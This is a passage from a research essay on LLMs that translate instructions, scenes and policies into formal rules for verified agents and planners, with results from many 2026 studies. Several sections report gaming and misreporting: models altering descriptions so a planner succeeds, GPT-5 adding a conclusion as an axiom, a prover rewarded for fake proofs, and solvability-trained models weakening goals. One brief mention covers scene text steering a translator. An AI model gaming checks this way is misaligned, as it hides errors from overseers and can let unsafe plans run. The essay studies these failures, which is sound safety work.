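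### Comparing generated rules with reference rules

Researchers who want to judge the file itself can compare either its content or its behaviour with that of a reference file.

Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, compare content. For each action i, let Pᵢ be the set of preconditions in the generated file and Rᵢ the set in the reference. The score for preconditions is the average F1 over all N actions,

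(1/N) Σᵢ 2|Pᵢ ∩ Rᵢ| / (|Pᵢ| + |Rᵢ|),

and parameters and effects have scores of the same form. An older measure, action reconstruction error, also compares the predicates in each action with the reference.

If the kitchen file lacks only the flammability precondition, "switch on" scores 0 and the other three actions score 1, for an average of 75%. A file that expresses the same rule with a predicate called "burnable" also scores 75%, although it is as safe as the reference, so the score doesn't separate harmless differences from dangerous ones.

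Measures of behaviour evaluate a generated domain file by the plans it produces. One such measure, heuristic domain equivalence, checks whether the plans for a set of test problems are valid under the reference domain. A redundant precondition doesn't affect the result, because the plans stay the same. But this measure detects the missing flammability rule only if one of the test problems has something flammable on the hob.

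Tantakoun and colleagues tested nine models on about 100 domains. When the models wrote one action at a time and had three rounds to correct errors, 93% of the files were executable. The average score was 70% for effects and 64% for preconditions. The researchers think preconditions are harder because people tend to state what an action does and leave its conditions implicit. The lower score for preconditions is a concern for safety because safety rules are mostly preconditions.

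In the same study, a second model reviewed each action against a checklist, which included missing preconditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed changes to 81% of the actions, and the score for preconditions fell from 66% to 55%. The reviewers often recommended deleting predicates that were needed. PDDLCoder's reviewer helped, perhaps because it looked at plans, where an error such as a ring sliding out from under another is easier to notice than a missing line in a precondition. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies used different models.

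### Policy documents

The same division between rules and facts applies to written policies, since an airline, for example, applies one baggage policy to millions of bags. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) use Claude Opus 4.7 to translate a policy once into an answer set program, a logic program whose rules can have defaults and exceptions. For each query, a smaller model extracts the relevant facts, such as the weight of each bag, without seeing the full policy, and a solver works out the answer.

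Nair and colleagues distinguish objective criteria, such as weight, from subjective ones, such as whether a message is meant to cause harm. Three of their four tests are mainly objective, and the fourth, on workplace conduct, is subjective. Only an exact match counts as correct.

| Model that extracts the facts | Baggage fees | Income tax | Basketball salary rules | Workplace conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
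| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 31% | 48% | 96% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 94% | 31% | 50% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 31% | 49% | 97% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 61% | 31% | 36% | 93% |
| Best of the four with the policy in the prompt and no logic program | 38% | 10% | 39% | 96% |

In the tax column, four models of very different sizes got the same score, and they also tied at each level of difficulty (58%, 28% and 7%). The errors most likely come from the translated program and the fixed code around it, which all four models share. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations but don't name the domains. If the shared translation is at fault, it produced a wrong answer for 69% of 300 taxpayers. A wrong fact does much less damage. When Granite read gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, one person's tax came out $1,956 off.

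Even so, the faulty program did better than asking the models directly, which never got more than 10% of the tax answers right.

For workplace conduct, the logic made almost no difference. The rules are as simple as "Do not work under the influence of drugs or alcohol", so the solver has little to work out. The model that extracts the facts has to make the difficult judgement. Granite flagged a reminder that vape pens break the workplace policy, treating it as if its author had admitted to using one.

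*Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) has a similar purpose, checking a chatbot's answers against company policy. Hou, Erata and colleagues trained a small model to write SMT-LIB, the input language of logic solvers such as Z3. They trained it on a larger model's translations, choosing among several for each sentence. A translation counts as correct if Z3 finds no case where it differs from the reference formula. The trained model got 44% right on the first attempt, and 55% right in at least one of ten attempts. The test used a general set of logic exercises called FOLIO and supplied the vocabulary, so the results don't show how well the method handles a real policy.

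The prompt for those exercises also contains a mistake. Its worked example translates "Rina is either dependent on caffeine or a student, but not both" as a negated "exclusive or", which is true exactly when Rina is both or neither. The formula for a second sentence has the same error. Both formulas parse, and specialists in translating language into logic presumably looked at them many times.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate policies for AI agents into Cedar, a language for permissions. Gemini 3 Pro writes the rules. A program checks them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never have an effect, and another model compares them with the original text. In the test, the agents worked with medical records under a policy of 88 rules, 23 of which earlier researchers had coded by hand.

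Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs and counted how many the Cedar rules would have blocked. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to write to a record. They take this as evidence that the translation covers more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded rules. The translation may cover more, but the block rate is not enough to show it, because a policy that forbade all writing would score 100%. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate who the patient is and get confirmation before writing. Those blocks were correct if the agents never did so, but the block rate doesn't show whether they did. Mondl and colleagues did not measure usefulness, and they warn that developers switch off protections that get in the way too much.

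The comments in their Cedar files list what the translation omits, so a reviewer can at least see the gaps. Cedar can block an action, but it cannot evaluate what an agent writes in conversation, so the files leave out the ban on helping to re-identify patients, along with whole sections of the policy.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Some gaps are already present in the document. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied them in non-disclosure agreements. An existing dataset pairs passages from such contracts with statements, and labels each statement as following from the passage, contradicting it or neither. Wang and colleagues applied a strict definition. For a passage P and a statement H,

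- H follows from P if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, meaning that no situation makes P true and H false.
- H contradicts P if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable.
- Otherwise the label is "neutral".

Under this definition 109 labels changed, and 89 of them became "neutral". In one example, a contract limits the use of information to the purpose for which it was disclosed. Most readers would infer that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement, but this inference assumes that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. People also found these cases hard. Two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were over whether a statement followed or was neutral.

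Wang and colleagues then had five models translate the passages and statements into logic. Either Z3 worked out the label from the formulas, or the model worked it out itself while supposedly acting as the solver. All five models scored higher than Z3 did on their formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 83%, compared with 75% for Z3. But the models often gave a definite answer where Z3, running on their formulas, returned "neutral". This happened in 15% of cases for GPT-OSS and 29% for Qwen, even without counting Qwen's invalid inputs. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", because an informal judgement passes for the result of a formal one.

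This is a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness. The models were right more often than the solver because they filled gaps in their own formulas, but nobody can check an answer that doesn't follow from those formulas. The solver's answers always follow from the formulas, so its mistakes can be traced to a missing or wrong one. The trade-off is probably smaller than the gap in scores, since part of that gap comes from broken code. For Llama 3.1 8B, 29% of the programs were still unusable after three repair attempts.

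Instructing the model to write down its assumptions did not solve the problem. When it translated a clause about returning materials, it still added permissions and obligations that had no basis in the text.

*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey by Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), explains that a formula is correct only relative to a signature (the list of symbols), a labelling (what each symbol means in ordinary language) and a theory (the background assumptions). Most research leaves the labelling and the theory implicit, and Brunello and colleagues found no work that directly evaluates the choice of symbols.

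In the kitchen example, the safety rule σ contains the words "on" and "flammable". L determines whether a towel hanging over the edge of the hob counts as "on" it. T might contain the assumption that all towels are flammable, which the household would never think to mention. The rule can match the household's words exactly and still fail because of L or T.

Wang and colleagues propose having the solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would turn "neutral" into a definite answer, then asking a lawyer only about those. This uses the lawyer's time well, and it works because a missing assumption leaves the legal question open. Classical planning has no "neutral" result, so when the flammability precondition is missing, the planner still finds a plan and nothing prompts anyone to ask about towels.

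### Writing the rules once

In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue that language models should be used before any particular task arrives, to generate a symbolic solver for a whole family of problems. People or programs can verify the solver once, then reuse it with little computation and little further need for the model. They argue that having a model produce each plan, even with some search added, is inherently unreliable and takes a lot of computation every time. They present generating solvers as a direction for research and discuss the limitations of current methods.

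In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), a model writes planning programs for whole domains, together with proofs that a machine checks. This verification is very strong, but the guarantee is relative to the formal description of the domain, which is part of the prompt. A proof of this kind would still hold if the description of a kitchen left out the flammability rule.

Reusing a domain file makes the rules safer only if someone reviews the file. Suppose that each generated file has a 5% chance of a serious omission. A system that writes new rules for each of 1,000 tasks will plan about 50 of them under faulty rules. A system that writes one file and reuses it has a 5% chance of planning all 1,000 under faulty rules, which also averages 50. But reviewing one file is practical, while reviewing 1,000 is not. If the reviewer catches four in five serious omissions, the average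 falls to 10, though there is still a 1% chance that all 1,000 tasks are planned under faulty rules.

A reviewer can compare a document with its translation sentence by sentence, and can run cases with known answers. A handful of worked tax returns would have immediately exposed the problem in the tax program. Tests can miss rare hazards, so finding those requires reading the rules. If one scene in 1,000 has a towel on the hob, a test on 300 random scenes has a 74% chance of containing none (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), but a person who reads the four actions in the kitchen file can see that "switch on" has no precondition. Readers can miss errors too, as the sentence about Rina shows.

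A missing rule is much harder to notice if the document never contained it. A reviewer who checks the kitchen file against the household's one safety rule will confirm that the rule is there, but may not think of a pan boiling dry. The review also becomes outdated if the household replaces its electric hob with a gas one.

Reviewing the rules cannot reveal errors in the facts supplied later. For baggage fees, the same translated program got all 300 answers right when GPT-OSS extracted the facts, but 39% wrong when Granite extracted them.

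## Is the gap wider than it was with earlier perception components?

Suppose two kitchen robots run the same verified agent. One has a classifier, trained on photographs of hobs, that reports whether the hob is clear, and the other has a vision-language model that writes the whole problem file. For both robots, the proof does not establish whether the agent's beliefs are true.

Nobody seems to have tested a language model and an earlier perception component with the same agent and counted the harmful errors, so we have to compare them point by point. The language model can make more kinds of errors, but it may make fewer of them in an ordinary, untidy kitchen.

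| Point | Classifier | Language model | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be wrong | A few beliefs | Facts, and often goals and rules | Wider |
| Possible outputs | A short list in the code | No complete list | Wider |
| Reaction to a failed plan | None | May change the description until a plan exists | Wider |
| Text in the scene or document | Little effect | Can steer the output | Probably wider |
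| Visibility of errors | None look like errors | A few do | Slightly narrower |
| Objects that nobody listed | Missed | Often recognised | Narrower |
| Questions about a reading | Impossible | Possible | Narrower |
| Confidence scores | Imperfect | Imperfect, and missing for omissions | No like-for-like measurement |
| Repeated errors | Known problem | Known problem | No like-for-like measurement |

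### More kinds of error and no list of outputs

The cruise control agent received four beliefs, so the model checker had at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations to try at any moment. Engineers could test each belief separately, and they wrote the goals and rules themselves.

A translator that writes only facts makes the same kind of error as a classifier. It can make other kinds when it also writes the goal or the rules. For example, it may drop "but don't let it boil" from the goal or the flammability precondition from the rules. Engineers can avoid most of these additional errors by writing the domain file themselves and having people choose goals from a menu, but they then lose much of the benefit of a language model.

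Even the facts have too many combinations to try one at a time. In the soup kitchen, each item has five possible facts (two for its place, and one each for flammable, warm and in the gripper), and the hob and the hand have one each, so n items give 5n + 2 facts. Two items give 12 facts and 4,096 combinations. Ten items give 52 facts and about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ combinations, and the translator may still name an eleventh item.

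This makes exhaustive checking impossible, but proof is still possible. The guarantee for the lunar rover holds for any inventory, however wrong, because the proof covers preconditions in general. But the proof needs a fixed set of predicates. If a model invents the predicates too, the safety rule may use "flammable" while the facts use "burnable", and then the rule never applies.

A translator also reads any writing in the scene or document, so a label or a stray sentence can steer its output. A classifier that only reports whether the hob is clear has no closely comparable vulnerability.

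### Agents whose beliefs are sentences

The agents that Dennis and colleagues verified follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, in which a program selects plans by comparing their conditions with its stored beliefs. An engineer can identify the relevant beliefs from the code, because only beliefs that appear in a plan's conditions can affect which plan the program selects.

*BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) replaces these symbols with sentences. Its agent, NatBDI, acts in ScienceWorld, a text game with tasks from school science such as melting ice. The agent splits each description of a room into sentences and stores them as beliefs. A person writes the plans in a similar style: if the task is to get the metal pot, and you are in the kitchen and see the cupboard closed, then open the cupboard and take the pot. To check whether its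 beliefs satisfy a plan's conditions, the agent uses a neural network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. If no plan applies, it uses a policy learned by trial and error.

People who cannot program can read NatBDI's beliefs and write its plans. The drawback, which Ichida and colleagues acknowledge, is that matching is looser than logic. In their example, a sentence about airlines that saw their costs grow counts as implying that some companies reported cost increases, although a company can see its costs grow without reporting it.

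In the kitchen, a plan might require that nothing on the hob can burn, while the agent believes "There is a folded cloth on the hob." A good inference network would detect the conflict even if nobody had declared cloth flammable, which a PDDL planner cannot do. But the decision to switch on the hob then depends on the network's output for two sentences, and a model checker cannot test every possible sentence.

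An engineer could keep part of the old proof by treating each handwritten condition as a switch that the network turns on or off, and having a model checker try every combination. This would show what the agent does when the network accepts a condition, but not that the condition follows from the agent's beliefs. It would also leave out the learned policy.

*A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026), a University of Utah report, drops even the fixed conditions. A language model makes up belief names and plans while the agent runs. One test question asks how many thousand hours the runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to reach the Moon at his marathon pace. The plan stores his speed under the name "denominator", and a program checks whether a belief with that name exists. About 90% of the agent's checks have this form, and they pass whatever the value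 is. In one run the agent searched for the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace, and answered 0.00036 instead of 17.

The opposite failure also occurred. When a step stored its result under an unexpected name, the check failed, or later steps waited for a belief that never appeared. New beliefs in this system overwrite old ones with the same name, yet even the published example uses the name "target_entity" for both the distance to the Moon and Kipchoge's speed.

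The agent answered only 5 of 53 questions correctly in a single pass. This is weak evidence against free-text beliefs, because the model was small (Qwen3-8B) and Lawton and colleagues trace most failures to poor web searches and files the agent never opened. The missing vocabulary is a more basic problem, because even with a better model, a verifier would have nothing to enumerate before the run.

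Textual beliefs are nevertheless becoming popular. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes the reasoning they allow as complex but "possibly unreliable". A project description on Louise Dennis's website, *Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language* (2026), proposes rebuilding NatBDI inside an established agent framework. Rebuilding it this way might make a partial proof easier, but the project's milestones do not include one.

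### Errors that look like correct output

A classifier's errors can't be seen in the form of its output, because "the hob is clear" is a valid report whether or not it is true. Most of a translator's errors are just as hard to see. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) lists 137 errors found in failed translations, of which only 2 were syntax errors. Another 32 omitted part of the requirement, 29 were badly formed propositions, and 23 could make the formula true even when the system violated the requirement.

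*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) points out that a solver's verdict doesn't reveal an unfaithful description if a faithful one would lead to the same verdict. The translator still has a small advantage over the classifier, because some of its wrong files have no plan, and somebody notices the failure.

Retries can eliminate this advantage. Suppose that out of 100 files, 80 are right, 10 are wrong and have no plan, and 10 are wrong but have one. The system returns the 10 unsolvable files to the model, which corrects 5 and makes the other 5 solvable but still wrong. The planner now succeeds on all 100 files instead of 90, and 85 files are correct instead of 80. But the number of wrong files that nobody notices has risen from 10 to 15.

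### Changing the description until a plan exists

A more serious worry is that the model will distort the translation to make the planner succeed. Suppose the towel on the hob is stuck under a pot too heavy for the robot to lift. If the file describes this accurately, no plan exists. If the model deletes (flammable towel), the planner finds a plan at once, and VAL accepts it. VAL's repair advice for the blocked action lists this fact as one of the two that could change. The classifier could not react like this because it never received the planner's result.

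Some systems push the model in this direction. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), the model revises its file until it is executable or the budget runs out. The repair prompt in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) also calls for a solvable problem, but instructs the model to prefer the original description if the feedback conflicts with it. The instruction is sensible, but the model may not follow it.

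*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested for such behaviour directly, using logic problems instead of plans. Each problem has premises in English and a conclusion that the model has to judge true, false or uncertain. The model writes axioms, a theorem and a proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean accepts whatever axioms it is given, so a model can "prove" a conclusion by declaring it an axiom. Kim and colleagues count an unfaithful translation as gaming if it makes possible a proof that a faithful one would not have allowed, whether or not the model intended this.

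They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 problems, with three runs per condition and up to three attempts to fix code that did not compile. In the "unified" setting, the model wrote the translation and the proof together, under one of three conditions:

- It could choose its answer freely.
- It had to prove "true" in one run and "false" in another, or report failure.
- It had the same task, but with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and without an example of how to report failure.

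A faithful translation cannot support proofs of both a conclusion and its negation, so finding both is a warning sign. Kim and colleagues also looked at proofs that gave wrong answers, and had Claude Opus 4.5 judge whether the translations were faithful.

Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in this setting. When told what to prove, the models reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases. The judge considered the translation faithful in 95 of the 124 proofs with wrong answers. A valid proof from faithful axioms should not give a wrong answer, so faulty dataset labels, ambiguous questions or the judge's own mistakes probably explain many of these. Pressure may have had some effect, since 17 of the 49 wrong proofs written with the hint were unfaithful, compared with 12 of the 75 written without it. Proofs in both directions were also rare on FOLIO, the larger of the two problem sets. After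 the researchers removed eight problems with contradictory premises or a wrong label, at most four such cases remained in any condition.

Splitting translation and proof into two separate calls made things worse. The second call had to prove the theorem without changing the axioms, but GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 additions that Kim and colleagues analysed, 59 were just the conclusion itself. Runs with added axioms took more attempts on average than runs of the same problems without them (2.06 against 1.31), which suggests that GPT-5 added axioms after failing to prove the theorem from the original ones.

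DeepSeek-R1 made its errors in the translation itself and almost never changed the axioms. In one problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most in the last summer Olympics. The premises omit the fact that those Olympics took place in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were the conclusion, after writing in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". GPT-5 translated the same premise faithfully, found no proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain".

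A program can detect GPT-5's additions by comparing the axioms before and after the proof. DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation left nothing to compare, and the judge missed it. Checking the final answer would not have revealed it either, because the answer, "true", was correct. Kim and colleagues checked 50 cases by hand and found six errors that the judge had missed.

The finding that gaming is rare therefore applies only to gaming that leaves a trace. It also covers only two models from 2025 and doesn't include planning. Still, it is good evidence against the stronger fear that a model controlling both steps will routinely cheat.

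Training can change this. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports rewarding a model for proofs that passed a checker. The pass rate surged around the 80th training step because the model had learned to produce fake proofs. The checker examined the syntax and the definition of the theorem, but the model could edit everything around them. Repairing the reward stopped most of the cheating. *AIProver* (2026) rejects any proof that relies on an axiom the model introduced. It also gives an unfinished proof of the right theorem a higher reward (0.50) than a complete proof of the wrong one (0.30).

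A planning system could likewise lock the facts before the planner runs and reject later changes unless a new image supports them. This would stop a model from deleting (flammable towel) after a failed search, but it wouldn't help if that fact had been missing from the start.

### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

An engineer can test a hob classifier's confidence by checking whether about 90% of the pictures it rates 90% likely to show a clear hob do show one. Classifiers often fail this test, particularly on pictures unlike their training data. But the test is easy to run because the hob classifier has few possible outputs.

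For translators, the result depends on the uncertainty score. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, had five models translate reasoning problems into SMT-LIB. The usual score, based on the model's uncertainty about each token, failed to identify the wrong translations. They then sampled several translations of each problem and measured how much the grammatical constructions varied. On logic tasks, this kind of score ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one over 93% of the time, but other tasks needed different scores.

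Asking the model to state its confidence is less promising. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of a vision-language model's written reasoning and measured how much its stated confidence changed. Stated confidence in its visual perception barely changed in roughly 64% to 73% of cases. After training meant to improve calibration, that share rose to 70% to 79%, so stated confidence depended even less on the reasoning.

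Scores can be useful without being accurate. Azran and colleagues took GPT-4.1's probability for each fact and planned for several likely states at once. On simple household tasks from ViPlan, with the information about hidden objects removed, success rose from 40.0% when each answer was treated as certain to 86.7% with this method. They don't expect good calibration for objects outside the picture, because models mostly learn from questions about visible things, so they let the model answer "null", which counts as 50%. They did not test a trained classifier, so the result doesn't show which component has the better scores.

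Unlike a translator, a hob classifier always gives a score for "clear", even when it is wrong. If a translator writes the problem file in one pass and leaves out the towel, the file has no line about the towel and so no score to inspect.

### Whether the same errors come back

Translating a requirement several times exposes errors that vary between attempts, but the most common reading may still be too weak and let violations through. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) give the example "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A model may translate this as requiring a certificate from both sides, or as accepting any valid credential. They grouped translations with the same meaning and chose the largest group. Experts judged this choice unsafe for five of 20 security properties from Amazon Web Services.

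Using a second model helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of models that judge the same claims. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two independent models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both be wrong on 0.5% of false claims. If the errors had a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' text answers, both models would be wrong on 2.1%, more than four times as many. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false.

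Choosing models from different families barely changed the rate of shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues used one method to read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the rate fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, although the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another method, the rate of shared errors rose slightly.

Studies outside planning also find that language models make correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated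 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

None of this proves that older classifiers were more independent. Gorbett and colleagues take their measure from 2001 research on classifier ensembles, where it was called "double fault". Classifiers trained on similar pictures also make similar mistakes. The gap could still be wider in practice, because a few general models may end up supplying facts to many robots.

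### What a general model does better

Older perception components also had a large gap, as TaxiNet's errors on dark images showed. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) compare language models with older knowledge bases, whose explicit rules anyone could audit. Those knowledge bases failed on anything their rules did not cover, and adding knowledge was slow, largely manual work. Similarly, getting a robot to recognise another kind of object took more training pictures, another detector or another handwritten rule.

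One general model replaces many of these parts and the connections between them. The closest to a direct comparison is a test by Azirar and colleagues, in which the same small model described photographs of blocks far more accurately alone than as part of ViLaIn, an older pipeline. ViLaIn also contained a language model, so this didn't test a classifier in front of a verified agent. But the result suggests that narrow components can lose information that a general model keeps.

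The benefit should be largest for objects that nobody listed. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of the towels, paper bags and wooden spoons on a hob, but one in five flammable objects left there is something else. The detector misses 0.8 × 1% + 20% = 20.8% of all flammable objects. It would still score 99% on an ordinary test, because the test pictures would show only the listed objects. A general model that notices 90% of flammable objects of every kind misses only 10%, even though it is worse at spotting towels. These rates are invented, and it would be useful to measure the real ones.

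People can also question a language model about its reading, for example by asking what else is on the hob or whether the cloth might burn. They can't do this with a classifier that reports only "clear" or "not clear". In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report a case in which the accuracy of LTL translations rose from 44.4% to 86.1% when ambiguities could be resolved interactively.

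A model's written reasoning can reveal a misreading that is not obvious from its formula. In another of Kim and colleagues' cases, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. The judge missed the change, but a person could have found this interpretation in the model's reasoning. Such explanations are useful clues, but the findings on stated confidence are a reason not to treat them as reliable evidence.

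Finally, general models improve without any work by the robot's engineers. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck, but they cite the Planetarium results from 2024, which are a poor guide to current models. The 2025 models that Balyo and colleagues tested did much better, although on an easier task.

Each release can also bring different errors. An engineer who installs a new model has to measure P(T) again, even if its average score is higher, because it may be better at reading labels but worse at noticing black towels. A classifier that nobody updates will keep missing the same oven glove, but its test results remain valid as long as the kitchen stays the same.

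## Can a wrong translation be caught before the plan runs?

A translator's mistakes do no harm if a check rejects the faulty file before the robot moves. Most systems already have three automatic checks. A parser reads the file, a type checker compares it with the domain file, and the planner tries to solve it. They would deal with four mistakes in the soup kitchen's problem file as follows:

| Mistake in the problem file | First check to catch it |
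|---|---|
| A closing bracket is missing | Parser |
| (on towel), with no place given | Type checker, because "on" takes two arguments |
| (hand-empty) is missing | Planner, because the robot can't pick anything up |
| The towel is missing | None |

VAL doesn't help with the last mistake either. To catch it, a check has to compare the file with something else, such as the original description, a second translation or what somebody in the kitchen knows.

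### A repair loop with a critic

When a file fails a check, many systems send it back to the model. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues combine the three automatic checks with a language model that acts as a critic. Their loop has five steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini receives a description and a domain file, in some runs with one worked example from the same domain, and writes a problem file.
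2. A parser reads the file. Another program checks that the file declares every object it uses and that every predicate has the right name, number of arguments and types.
3. A planner looks for a plan, and VAL checks any plan it finds.
4. The critic, a separate call to the same model, compares the file with the description and lists any mismatches. It also receives the results of the earlier checks.
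5. If everything passes, the loop accepts the file. Otherwise the model gets its draft back with the list of complaints, and instructions to make the smallest edits that resolve them.

The loop gives up after three attempts, or earlier if the model returns the same file twice.

After the loop finished, Rosa and colleagues used Planetarium's equivalence test to compare its files with correct ones, which the loop never had. With an example in the prompt, the loop accepted 35 of 60 Planetarium files (58.3%), but only 25 of the 60 (41.7%) were equivalent to the reference. The other 10 accepted files described a different problem. Repair added four accepted files but only one equivalent file.

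They also read 24 files themselves and agreed with the critic on 13. The critic had accepted 12 files, nine of which were faithful to the description, and rejected 12, eight of which were also faithful. One wrong rejection was based on the claim that a crate could not be "clear" while resting on another crate, although "clear" only means that nothing is on top. One wrongly accepted file left out the description's requirement to use as few battery recharges as possible.

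In this sample the critic caught four of seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of 17 faithful ones. If those rates held in general, and 10% of files were wrong to begin with, the share of wrong files among those accepted would be

P(wrong | accepted) = (0.1 × 3/7) / (0.1 × 3/7 + 0.9 × 9/17) ≈ 8.3%.

The critic would lower P(T), the translation term in the bound on harm, from 10% to 8.3%, but it would also reject nearly half of all files. A sample of 24 is too small to estimate these rates precisely, but the results give no reason to rely on this critic.

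A wrong rejection also makes the model change a correct file. When the prompt contained an example, 71.7% of first attempts in three domains about depots, deliveries and satellites matched the reference, but only 65.0% did after repair. Rosa and colleagues don't isolate the cause of the drop, though wrong rejections are a likely one.

A further drawback is that when a description has two readings and only one gives a solvable problem, the critic is instructed to prefer that one unless the text clearly rules it out. This makes sense on a benchmark where every task has a solution, but in a kitchen where the towel is stuck under a heavy pot, it favours the reading that lets the robot go ahead.

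### When a mismatch is not an error

The loop's results look much worse for problems in PDDL 2.1, a version of the language with durations and numerical quantities. With an example in the prompt, the loop accepted 73.3% of files, and only 6.7% matched the reference. But no equivalence test exists for these domains, so Rosa and colleagues used a stricter comparison. It ignores the names of objects but requires the same objects, initial facts and goal facts, and the same quantity to minimise or maximise. If the reference for the soup kitchen doesn't mention a spoon on the counter, a file that does would fail, even if the spoon is there.

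Planetarium's domains allow both tests, so we can estimate how many correct files the stricter test rejects. When Claude Opus 4.7 worked without an example, all of its final files were equivalent to the reference, but 23.3% of them failed the stricter test.

The appendix has results for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, again with one example in the prompt:

| Model | Planetarium: accepted | Planetarium: equivalent to reference | PDDL 2.1: accepted | PDDL 2.1: strict match |
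|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.3% | 41.7% | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 96.7% | 13.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21.7% |

The newer models have nearly solved these Planetarium tasks with little help from the loop, since at least 96% of their first attempts were already equivalent. For PDDL 2.1, some mismatches are probably real errors, like the omitted recharges, but nobody has counted how many.

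The high scores are weak evidence that the newer critics can catch errors, because almost none of the files they checked were wrong. When GPT-5.5 worked without an example, four of its 59 completed files were not equivalent to the reference, and the loop accepted all four.

### Training on the planner's verdict

Developers can also use the planner's feedback during training. *NL-PDDL-Bench*, from *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, has about 460,000 descriptions paired with solvable problem files. Among the well-formed files Llama 3.1 8B produced, fine-tuning on such pairs raised the share that had a plan from 9.7% to 80.1%. Adding a repair loop when the model was in use raised it only to 80.7%.

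This loop would accept the file without the towel, because that file is solvable. The training method has a similar weakness. In the second stage of training, the model learns to prefer correct files to spoiled copies, which have either no plan or a much worse one. Leaving out the towel makes the soup plan shorter, so the spoiled copies are unlikely to include that kind of mistake.

Rewarding a model only for writing solvable files may not make its translations more faithful. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write both the domain and the problem file. Without this training, the model wrote solvable files for 34.8% of tasks and files that were both solvable and faithful for 27.1%. A version rewarded only for solvable files reached 39.8% solvable but fell to 25.6% faithful. The test conditions may have differed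 slightly, so the drop in faithfulness could be noise, but the increase in solvable files clearly brought no increase in faithful ones. Weakened goals were the most common fault, at 38% of the unfaithful files, which is unsurprising because an easier goal makes a plan easier to find.

To address this, they trained one model to write the files, predict whether the planner will succeed, and repair files that fail. This version wrote solvable files for 70.8% of tasks and faithful ones for 66.3%. Of its solvable files, 6.4% were unfaithful, compared with 35.7% for the version rewarded for solvability alone.

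The improvement is large, and it is a little puzzling because the judge also learns only from the planner's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues prove that the judge's average error, as a measure of correctness, is at most ε + δ, where ε is the share of files on which the planner's verdict and true correctness disagree, and δ is the judge's error in predicting the planner. But ε grows when a model learns to weaken goals, so the bound is reassuring only if that problem is already small. In practice, the judge gave faithful files an average score of 0.76 and solvable but unfaithful ones 0.48. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it picks up signs of structural quality. The result would be more convincing if somebody repeated it with a larger model and in more than four domains.

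### Building the problem in smaller steps

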